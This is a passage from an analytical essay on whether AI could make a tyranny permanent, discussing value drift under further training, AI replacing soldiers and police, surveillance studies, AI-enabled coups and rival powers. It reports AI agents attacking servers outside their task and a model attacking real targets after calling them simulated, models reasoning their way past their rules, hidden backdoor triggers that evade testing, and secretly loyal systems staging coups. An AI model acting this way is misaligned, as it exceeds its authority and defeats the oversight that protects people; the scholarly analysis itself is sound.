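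A mind has to compute as well as store information, and an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. To prevent this, a computer can run each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. Each extra pair of runs makes an error much less likely, so the number of runs per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reliable computation of w steps therefore takes on the order of w log w operations, a result that Finnveden and colleagues trace to the mathematician John von Neumann. If each run has a 1% chance of error, 19 runs of every step keep the chance of any error in a trillion steps below 1%. For a trillion trillion steps, 35 runs are enough. These figures ignore errors in picking the most common result, which more careful schemes can also correct.

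Voting does not help if an earthquake destroys the whole computer, so the regime would also keep copies in distant places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any day, and it replaces a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day in a billion years is about 0.04%. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues think natural disasters of that size are very rare. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight with dust, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power instead.

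They consider this part of their argument solid, and it is hard to fault as a claim about storage. But error correction only ensures that a computer does what its program specifies. It doesn't prevent a mind from changing its values by learning or thinking, because that can happen while the program runs correctly.

### Rulers who do not die

MacAskill's other example is Stalin, who he imagines could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody interfered from outside. The copies would have replaced Stalin's rivals as well as keeping him in power past his natural lifespan. Curing old age alone would probably lengthen the average dictator's rule by only a few years, because rivals remove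 most dictators before they die of old age.

However, copies of Stalin might not get along. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a person might pursue its own happiness at the expense of the others. Stalin himself had many of his closest colleagues killed. His copies would all want to be in charge, and each would know what the others were willing to do to get there.

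In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that immortality is far from enough to make values stable, since people's values change within one lifetime. A regime with immortal rulers could counter this drift by resetting them. Karnofsky imagines digital people living in virtual environments that return to an earlier state whenever some key feature changes, though he says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could modify emulated people to care only about its goals, but expect that designing new AI systems would give it more control.

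### Why a learning mind might change

People's values change with starvation, age, social pressure, and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that these tendencies evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, and that designers who understood how an AI system's goals form could leave many of them out. But an AI system that governs a country has to keep learning about the world, and learning could change its values.

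If an AI system's goals were in a separate file, its owners could protect that file and let everything else change. Hanson calls this "value modularity" and thinks there are good reasons to doubt that AGI will have it. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that AGI might lack it. People's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, they observe, and if AGI were similar, new experiences might shift its values. Hanson's doubt is therefore a good objection to inferring stable values from immortality alone, but *AGI and Lock-in* does not depend on that inference.

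In today's language models, the same billions of numbers determine both a model's values and everything else it does, so teaching it something new can weaken what it learned before. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which models with safety training were trained further on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models also did worse on tests of their values, although those that had learned the values from the start of training still scored higher than the rest.

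Other studies also suggest that values last longer if a model learns them early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from initial training is far more robust. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a model was more resistant to later, harmless training if it had studied its specification before its alignment training, though this result comes from a single run. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), models acquire most of their values when they learn to imitate example answers, and later training on people's preferences changes those values little.

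Developers may also be able to make good behaviour more resistant to later training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They then trained the model to give bad medical advice. It still behaved better on other tests than a comparison model given the same harmful training, but they say more work is needed to find out why.

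A model's values are harder to preserve when later training rewards it for violating them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small OpenAI model a constitution of five rules, one of which was to avoid harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that had never learned the constitution. By the end, the two models' rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

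In 92% of the cases where the model gave a harmful answer, its written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the model without the constitution. Reminding the trained model of its constitution did not restore its earlier refusal rate. A regime that rewarded its AI officials for results could likewise end up with officials who all still cited the constitution without applying it as intended.

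These experiments are good evidence that values do not stay fixed by default in a system that keeps learning. They don't show that a regime that made stability its main aim would fail to achieve it, because their methods were never meant to keep values fixed for centuries and Khursheed and colleagues' model is much weaker than today's best.

### Resets and the unaltered original

The simplest way to prevent changes from further training is to stop training the model. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could frequently reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested, as long as their work did not require a long memory. Other systems could supervise and retest those that did need a long memory. The supervising systems would know less about the work, so they would be less likely to be corrupted. Several systems with different experiences could vote on important decisions. For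 the hardest questions, the regime could start up an unaltered copy of the original system and consult it.

Some of the same experiments show that repeating old lessons helps. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, when 3,000 of the original safety examples were mixed into the chemistry material, attempts to get harmful answers again succeeded only about 2% of the time. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies very small networks that had learned to follow a rule of conduct and were then rewarded only for success at a task. Networks that learned from the newest experience alone went from almost never breaking the rule to breaking it more than 99% of the time, while those that kept replaying all their old experience broke it at most 0.01% of the time.

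An AI agent can also drift during a long task without further training, because it acts on a growing record of what has happened so far. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often drifted the same way. Resetting an agent would remove such a record, but an official can hardly govern without knowing what previous officials did.

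*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two ways an agent can drift during a long task. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from the information the agent is working with. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent has lost track of what it refers to. For example, an AI bodyguard might remain devoted to protecting the leader but protect the wrong person. Restating the goal would fix commitment drift but might not fix binding drift.

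Majority voting among AI systems works well against random changes in their values. If each of 101 systems independently has a 10% chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is practically zero. But if the same bad argument convinces all of them, voting won't correct the error.

Consulting the original has a different weakness, because the original knows nothing about the world since its creation. Suppose the founders of a regime ban private armies, and 500 years later officials ask the original whether a swarm of self-repairing factory machines counts as one. Somebody has to explain the machines first, and how they explain them could determine the answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose informing several copies in different ways, letting some of them advise on how to inform the others, and then having them all discuss the case. If the copies still agreed, the answer would probably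 not depend on who had briefed them.

The founders may never have had a view on some of the questions that arise later. For example, a charter that gives every person one vote has no obvious meaning once people can copy themselves. The original preserved mind could give a ruling, and all its copies might agree, but it would be making new law. Finnveden and colleagues admit that cases like this seem especially difficult, because an AI system has to define its goals in terms of other concepts, and those concepts may change. Preserving a mind therefore preserves a way of answering questions, and its founders may have hoped for more than that.

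This matters less to a ruler who would accept something close to his own values. Suppose each human heir has a 5% chance of abandoning the founder's aims. The chance that none does over 1,000 years, or 40 generations, is about 13%. If handing over to an AI system had a 30% chance of going wrong but no risk afterwards, the ruler would have a 70% chance of getting what he wanted. A regime whose values differed slightly from its founder's would be no easier for his subjects to escape.

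### Software decay

Hanson's other objection is that software decays even though it doesn't age. He explains how in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Programmers keep altering a large system to suit new hardware and new demands, and each alteration tangles together parts that used to be separate, which makes further changes harder and harder. Reorganising the system helps for a while, but its owners almost always end up discarding it and writing a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in the same way, and suspects that empires and perhaps a world government decay too.

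The systems that did the daily work of government would degrade in this way even if the archived original stayed unaltered, because somebody would have to adapt them to new conditions and eventually replace them. Each replacement might have slightly different values without anybody noticing. If a regime rebuilt its systems every 50 years, it would have to keep the risk of such a mistake below about 1 in 29,000 per rebuild to have an even chance of getting through a million years without one. Old systems could test the new ones before handing over, but nobody knows whether tests could be that reliable.

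In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggests that there is no easy way to prevent rot, but that anything that lasts a very long time must have some level that doesn't rot. One example from biology is histone H4, a protein that helps package DNA. Only two of its 102 amino acids differ between cows and peas, whose last common ancestor lived more than a billion years ago. It has changed so little because organisms with altered versions mostly died out. A regime could do something similar by constantly testing its AI systems and deleting any that had changed. But it would need a test for loyalty to its founder's values, whereas natural selection preserves whatever helps organisms reproduce.

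### Stopping the changes

A cautious enough regime could avoid most of these problems by preventing the changes that cause them. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that forbids any reasoning that might alter its values, which would end progress in philosophy. A more extreme version would also halt technological and social progress. Its AI systems would then have little left to learn, and the original would rarely face a question it couldn't answer.

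A ban on misleading moral arguments would be hard to write, because the regime would already have to know which arguments were misleading. It could forbid all moral philosophy instead, but new technology keeps raising moral questions, such as whether a copied person is a citizen, so it might have to restrict engineering as well. Those restrictions would deprive people of cures and inventions they would otherwise have had. If they also kept the regime from leaving Earth, it would die out with the planet's complex life, in perhaps one or two billion years.

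How much a ruler would mind giving up technological progress depends on what he wants. Someone who hoped to fill the galaxy with happy people would have to abandon that goal if he froze technology at today's level, while a tyrant who wanted only to stay in power would lose very little. Freezing progress is therefore most attractive to the kind of ruler whose permanent rule would be worst for everyone else.

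Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about stability beyond the millions of years that a stagnant civilisation could last on Earth, because longer periods would involve space travel, unknown physical events and perhaps aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they give at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. They are less certain about aligning the AI systems and keeping them aligned than about the other steps. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they say they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

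Their caution about drift matters a great deal over a million years, because an unforeseen source of drift would have plenty of time to act. The 20% figure is a judgement about what is feasible, and nobody has run anything like the institution they describe.

### If alignment fails

A regime that gave its AI systems the wrong goals would preserve the mistake unchanged. Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026 in which AI systems broke rules they knew. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. A ruler could not safely give such systems control of an army.

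*AGI and Lock-in* replies that a regime seeking permanence would face an easier version of the alignment problem than companies do, partly because it would need only human-level AI. If the regime had no rivals, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as spending years studying one system's internal workings. It could also run copies of the system through thousands of simulated crises to see whether any copy turned disloyal.

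Tests could still miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal the testers cannot fake. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the two factors of a particular number, and testers who did not know the factors could never find out what it would do then. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever it encounters something this unprecedented, and using tools that read its intentions directly. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for such tools could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

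If alignment failed and AI systems ended up in charge instead of the tyrant, his subjects would not regain power. A ruler who foresaw this might keep people in the most important posts, but he would then still have to worry about what they and their successors wanted.

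## Whether AI could replace the people rulers depend on

No ruler can guard a border, collect taxes or search a million homes alone. Other people have to do it, and they can refuse, do it badly, sell secrets to a rival or join a plot. Fixing a ruler's aims in an AI system would not remove this danger if people still had to carry out those aims. To remove every cause of a tyranny's fall, as the third premise requires, AI would also have to do the work of the soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation every regime has needed so far.

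### What rulers need from other people

States have always relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reliance explains much of what states do for their people. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Tax collection also works mainly because most people pay voluntarily.

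Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If the government badly mistreats the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse a particular order, as some militiamen did in Leipzig in 1989.

Needing people does not by itself make a ruler treat them well. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved. In Qatar, foreigners make up most of the workforce and have almost no political rights. People can restrain a ruler only when they can withhold something he needs, and usually only when many of them do it at once. For example, a government can imprison one person who refuses to pay taxes, but not half the country.

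Rulers have also looked for people who are less likely to refuse orders. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) report that Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026, the largest since 1979, by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to the protesters, but they can have ambitions of their own. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought slave soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because they had no local loyalties, and in 1250 the Mamluks took over the country.

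### An army loyal to one person

AI might give a ruler soldiers with no ambitions or local ties. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that if AI systems surpassed the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks, a leader could replace human staff with systems loyal only to him. He could then seize power without human supporters. This could happen even in an established democracy. For example, a head of state might push for military AI that puts his commands above the law, while competition with other countries rushes the armed forces into adopting it without proper safeguards.

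Opponents of an ordinary coup can strike or refuse to work for the new government. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI workers could replace them. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the people who helped him take power, and such people are often the greatest danger to a dictator.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do is about 36%. If copies of a single AI system held those posts, they would probably all respond in the same way, so the chance would be close to 95%. Real commanders influence one another, and a plotter can choose them carefully or replace those who hesitate, so 36% is probably too low. Still, a plotter with AI commanders would mainly need one system to comply, rather than 20 separate people.

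Davidson and colleagues also worry that the head of an AI company could direct its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that those systems could do the same to their successors. Military robots might then pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them. Another danger is that a few people in a company or government could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power until a coup became possible.

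These arguments explain how somebody might take power, but not how they would keep it for ever. They also apply only once AI can do the work. Until then, a ruler would depend on people to build, install and repair the machines that would replace them. Partial automation could give the remaining people more power. If an army of 100,000 robots needed 200 engineers to keep it running, those engineers could stop it, whereas 200 deserters from a human army of that size would hardly matter. The ruler would stop depending on such workers only once AI could also maintain the robots, run the power stations and make the chips.

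### States that no longer need their citizens

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence over the state without a coup or plot. People influence a state explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because it cannot function without their work. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue. A government would then have much less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content, and would risk less by taking away their rights.

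Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less need to listen to anyone else. Autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, had to invest in education to develop their economies, which Kulveit and colleagues think contributed substantially to both countries becoming democracies about two generations later. A dictator with AI workers could develop the economy without educating the public.

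Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway had long been a democracy when it discovered large offshore oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. A state that needs its citizens' taxes less may still answer to them if they already control it. But Norway's oil did not replace its soldiers, police or judges. Rentier states are evidence about what happens when a government needs less tax from its people, but not about what happens when it no longer needs their work, since no country has yet reached that point.

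The outcome might be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which crime and corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to enact and even what the law is. In the worse version, the state regards people as a security risk and they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies that failed to support basic human needs have always collapsed eventually, but that this might change once societies no longer relied on people. Even now, such a failure may not always bring down a government, since North Korea's survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands.

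People would probably notice some of this and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the theory for including only feedback that makes matters worse. The theory describes society sliding towards catastrophe with almost no opposition, although past technologies have provoked strikes, political movements and new laws. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause a major social conflict before the technology arrived.

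Kulveit and colleagues reply to a version of this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of that profit influencing politicians and public opinion, so each loss of human influence makes the next harder to resist. They add that firms and states that hold back from automation will fall behind those that do not. This reply explains why resistance might fail, but it does not show that resistance must fail. But conflict would not necessarily help ordinary people, since a frightened government might respond by automating its police sooner.

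### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence so far on what AI does for an autocratic government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. After unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province), its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter.

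Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because troubled places buy more of the technology, which would distort a simple comparison of places with and without it. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunderstorms affect whether people in a given prefecture also protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less additional unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases, a fairly large difference between prefectures, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half.

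Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run local governments. But the purchases were not random, and the result for AI without cameras was only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability primarily to AI.

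The study also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, measurable case of AI replacing people a regime depends on. Companies that won a first contract after unrest also released about 49% more software within two years than would otherwise have been expected, including products for commercial customers.

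Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a known petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Xu theorizes that dictators normally cannot tell determined opponents from people with milder complaints, so they spend on public services to keep the latter from joining a protest. With better information, they can imprison the determined opponents and spend less on everybody else.

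Xu compared changes over time in counties that got the system early with changes in the rest. Early completion raised spending on public security by 3.6% to 11.6%, depending on the method. In a later phase, which added street cameras, pilot counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others. The average was 0.13 per county, so this nearly doubled the number. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in counties with the system, and later pilot counties also fell behind in hospital beds and farm output. By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. The police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, but Xu's data cannot show which.

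This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim that a government does less for people when it needs their goodwill less. The effect was modest, though, and public services still grew in absolute terms. Officials, police officers and prison guards were also still needed to act on the system's alerts.

Other evidence also suggests that governments have used digital tools to help their security forces rather than replace them. A paper from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy around the world, finds that dictatorships use digital repression to make their older methods more effective. Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but the paper cannot establish whether this is the reason.

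None of this shows that full automation would make a regime permanent. For that, AI would have to remove nearly all the risk of revolt and of every other way the regime could end. A study of police with better software cannot settle whether that is possible, because it does not show what would happen without any human police.

### Repression without advanced AI

AI can be used harmfully without full automation. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six systems: number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, an Israeli military targeting system called Lavender, a policing platform in Xinjiang, and facial-recognition payments on the Moscow metro. They traced each one through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, using official documents, audits and investigative reporting.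 They found that similar features, such as linked government databases and weak oversight, enabled authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

They conclude that such practices do not require highly capable models. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras collected information, but simple rules determined whom the police detained. Moscow introduced the system in its metro as a convenient way to pay, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

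The Lavender case suggests that people can become a weak restraint on rulers even before AI replaces them. Their authority to say no helps only if they have the time and willingness to use it. Israel's military says its analysts check whether each proposed target is lawful under international law. According to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male. In Amsterdam, by contrast, city officials shut the welfare system down after audits found it biased.

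Sania and colleagues chose only systems with enough public documentation in English. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices but have not yet weighed those that prevent them, and they did not measure how much any system strengthened a government. Their finding supports the view that AI continues an old trend in surveillance. It does not show that simple AI could make a regime permanent, because replacing the officers who act on lists of people may take far more intelligence than sorting people into those lists.

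### The dictator's information problem

A dictator who punishes criticism makes it harder to find out what is happening. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can make this worse and undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). An AI system trained on censored newspapers and the statements of frightened citizens might overstate the ruler's popularity. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell says he wrote the 2022 article out of irritation with the historian Yuval Harari, whose 2018 essay had linked AI with authoritarian rule.

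Officials distort information too. *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese economic data, explains that central governments use statistics to monitor lower officials, which gives those officials a reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a case in which officials also controlled the software. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, depositors in Henan who could not withdraw their money from local banks planned to protest, and officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them travelling.

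Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI cannot solve the problem of finding a few dissidents among millions. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Arresting everyone it flags would create thousands of new grievances, while setting a stricter threshold would miss more of the real threats. People also learn to avoid suspicious words or leave their phones at home, so its training data goes out of date.

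Their arithmetic is right for a single scan, but a ruler with AGI could then have an AI detective investigate each of the 10,000. If the detectives were also 99% accurate and made independent mistakes, about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and a third round would leave about one. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that human checks slow such a system down, but AI detectives would largely remove that delay. But the detectives' mistakes would probably not be independent, since a harmless habit that misled one might mislead the next.

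Rulers have other ways to get around bad data. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that data from democracies, where people speak more freely, help authoritarian governments build AI for repression. AI officials with no careers to protect would also have less reason to falsify reports. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, so he values loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. He would not have to choose between the two if his subordinates were reliably both loyal and competent.

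A ruler with AI advisers would still have to want the truth to get good advice from them. He could train them never to question his creed, and their advice would then be as bad as a flatterer's. This seems especially likely in a regime that bans any reasoning that might change its values.

How much danger ignorance poses to such a regime depends on the kind of mistake it causes. A ruler needs to predict a revolt if he cannot trust his soldiers to put one down. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a theoretical model in which surveillance can itself stimulate dissent when citizens have access to public information. But if every soldier were a machine that would certainly obey, the ruler could be completely surprised by a crowd and still defeat it. Iran's government failed to prevent its uprising but survived by force. The information problem is therefore a good objection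 to the idea that surveillance alone could make a tyranny permanent, but a weaker one to the idea that a fully automated army could. It remains a serious problem when a mistake can destroy the regime, as a badly chosen war might.

### When the machines are disloyal

An army of machines could also turn on its ruler, as the Mamluks did. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that sanctions neither motivate nor constrain autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this problem as democracies. Dictators control their officials largely through fear of prison or death, and an AI system might not fear either.

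But rulers rely on punishment only because they can't choose what people want. A ruler could copy, test and retrain an AI general, but not a human one. This would not guarantee the AI's loyalty, but it would give him more ways to control it than he has to control people. Veitch's argument is most worrying for a ruler whose AI systems have already escaped his control.

A more ordinary danger for a ruler is that an automated army would depend on whoever trained it, held its passwords and could change its instructions. A dictator who replaced a million soldiers might still have to trust ten engineers. Ten engineers are easier to watch and reward than a million soldiers, but one of them might be able to take over the country, which a thousand mutinous soldiers can seldom do.

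Such a takeover might change as little for everyone else as when one Roman emperor replaced another. The new ruler would also inherit an army that obeyed him as reliably as it had obeyed his predecessor.

### Whether AI systems could refuse instead

If human refusal disappeared, refusal by AI systems might replace it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of AI models, describing how it wants them to think and behave. Anthropic observes there that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and worries that AI could remove this check. It wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It wants Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

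The standard is legitimacy as well as law, because a dictator who controls parliament can make almost any order lawful. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy.

AI refusal could in some ways be stronger than human refusal. When a Chinese general refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, his superiors found another officer. If every unit ran on copies of one AI system that would not fire on protesters, replacing one copy with another would not help. Rulers also could not coerce the system by threatening its family, as they could with a human officer.

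But a government that could retrain the system might be able to remove the refusal. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, rewarding a small model for breaking its constitution eventually made it about as harmful as a model that had never learned one. A ruler could also lie to the system about who was in the crowd, or divide a plan into tasks that each looked innocent. And the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models; the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

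Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but says it should not deceive its developers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Human soldiers can also turn against a ruler. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during the revolt against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and a firing squad shot him three days after he fled his headquarters. An AI army that could mutiny would be a much stronger check on a tyrant than one that could only refuse, but it would be far more dangerous if its judgement were wrong. Anthropic's limits are therefore reasonable while nobody can reliably verify an AI system's values.

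A dispute in early 2026 showed how a government might respond to limits on its use of AI. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law did not yet adequately address AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

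The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar protections. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

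The department's argument was serious because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a company that decided what an army's machines would refuse to do would itself have a great deal of power. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Amodei's argument was also serious, because a government can do much harm while obeying laws that were not written with AI in mind.

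The disagreement was about the terms of a contract. The company's managers refused, and neither statement described Claude refusing an order, so the government still depended on human cooperation. It could punish the managers and turn to another supplier, but it could not make them agree.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that secret loyalties in one developer's systems cannot decide the outcome. This protects well against a plot by a developer, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a developer that refuses to cooperate. A law requiring all military AI to refuse illegitimate orders would avoid this problem as long as courts and inspectors could enforce it. They could do so in a country that was still free, where refusal might stop a coup. An established tyrant would control the courts, the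 inspectors and the training of every new system, so AI refusal would be much less likely to bring him down.

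## Rivals, world power and how likely lock-in is

A tyrant whose machines protected him from his own people could still lose a war. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and drove out the Khmer Rouge. The third premise of the argument about AI therefore also requires that no outsider could end the regime. This could happen if one power had subdued all the others, or if several powers survived but could not attack one another.

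Nobody has come close to conquering the whole world. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols controlled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, and the British Empire controlled about a quarter of each at its peak. The Mongol empire broke up into rival khanates after a succession struggle began in 1260, so rivals can also come from inside an empire.

### Turning a lead in AI into dominance

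*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think AI could produce a more complete conquest. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does as much research as people do, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Fields that depend on slow experiments would speed up less.

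Small leads would then matter much more. At ten times the normal pace, a country six months ahead would have technology that its rival would normally need five years to match, which is longer than the four years the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She thinks there is a good chance that such a gap would become a vast difference in capability if AI greatly accelerated AI research, depending on how sharp the acceleration was.

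A country might also come to dominate by outgrowing everyone else. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. The forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that economists of AI often discuss the possibility of 30% growth a year. If a country with a quarter of world output grew that fast while everyone else grew 3% a year, it would produce 90% of the total after about 14 years. If AI spread widely enough for the others to grow 20% a year, reaching 90% would take about 41 years.

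How fast AI spreads therefore matters a great deal. Rivals can reinvent a system, buy it, copy it or steal it, and some developers let anyone download their models. But according to the same post, running AI at scale still takes hardware from a few companies, such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Nvidia is American, TSMC Taiwanese and ASML Dutch, so a leading country would need its allies' help to cut off its rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to keep data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, partly to prevent any one party from gaining too much power.

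Nuclear weapons could protect a country whose AI was years behind. If it launched 1,000 warheads, a missile defence that stopped 99% of them would let ten through, and one that stopped 99.9% would let one through on average. An attacker could first try to find and destroy the submarines that carry the weapons, or disable the systems that control them. AI might help with both, but no government could fully test such an attack before risking its cities on it. However, nuclear weapons are much better at deterring attacks than at stopping a rival's economy from growing, so a country that had fallen far enough behind might eventually accept terms it would once have gone to war to avoid.

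A podcast episode from Forethought (2026) considers whether control of space could break nuclear deterrence. Once its Starship rocket is flying, SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. The American government plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as part of a defence system called Golden Dome, and it might use its lead to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, fire lasers at them from the ground, or strike the launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the two guests, expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. A later president might choose differently, and a rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to threaten war before that happened.

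A country that subdued the others would also have to stop new rivals from emerging. 80,000 Hours imagines it monitoring everyone's technological progress and using its weapons against anyone who began to build power. This would be much easier if AI also prevented the kind of succession disputes that broke up the Mongol empire.

### Companies and their governments

A company with a large enough lead might overpower its own government. In Cotra's scenario, the company's AI is so far ahead that nothing else can defend against it, so the police and the army have to rely on the company for protection from its own systems. If those systems secretly obeyed the chief executive, AI throughout the state could act against it. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

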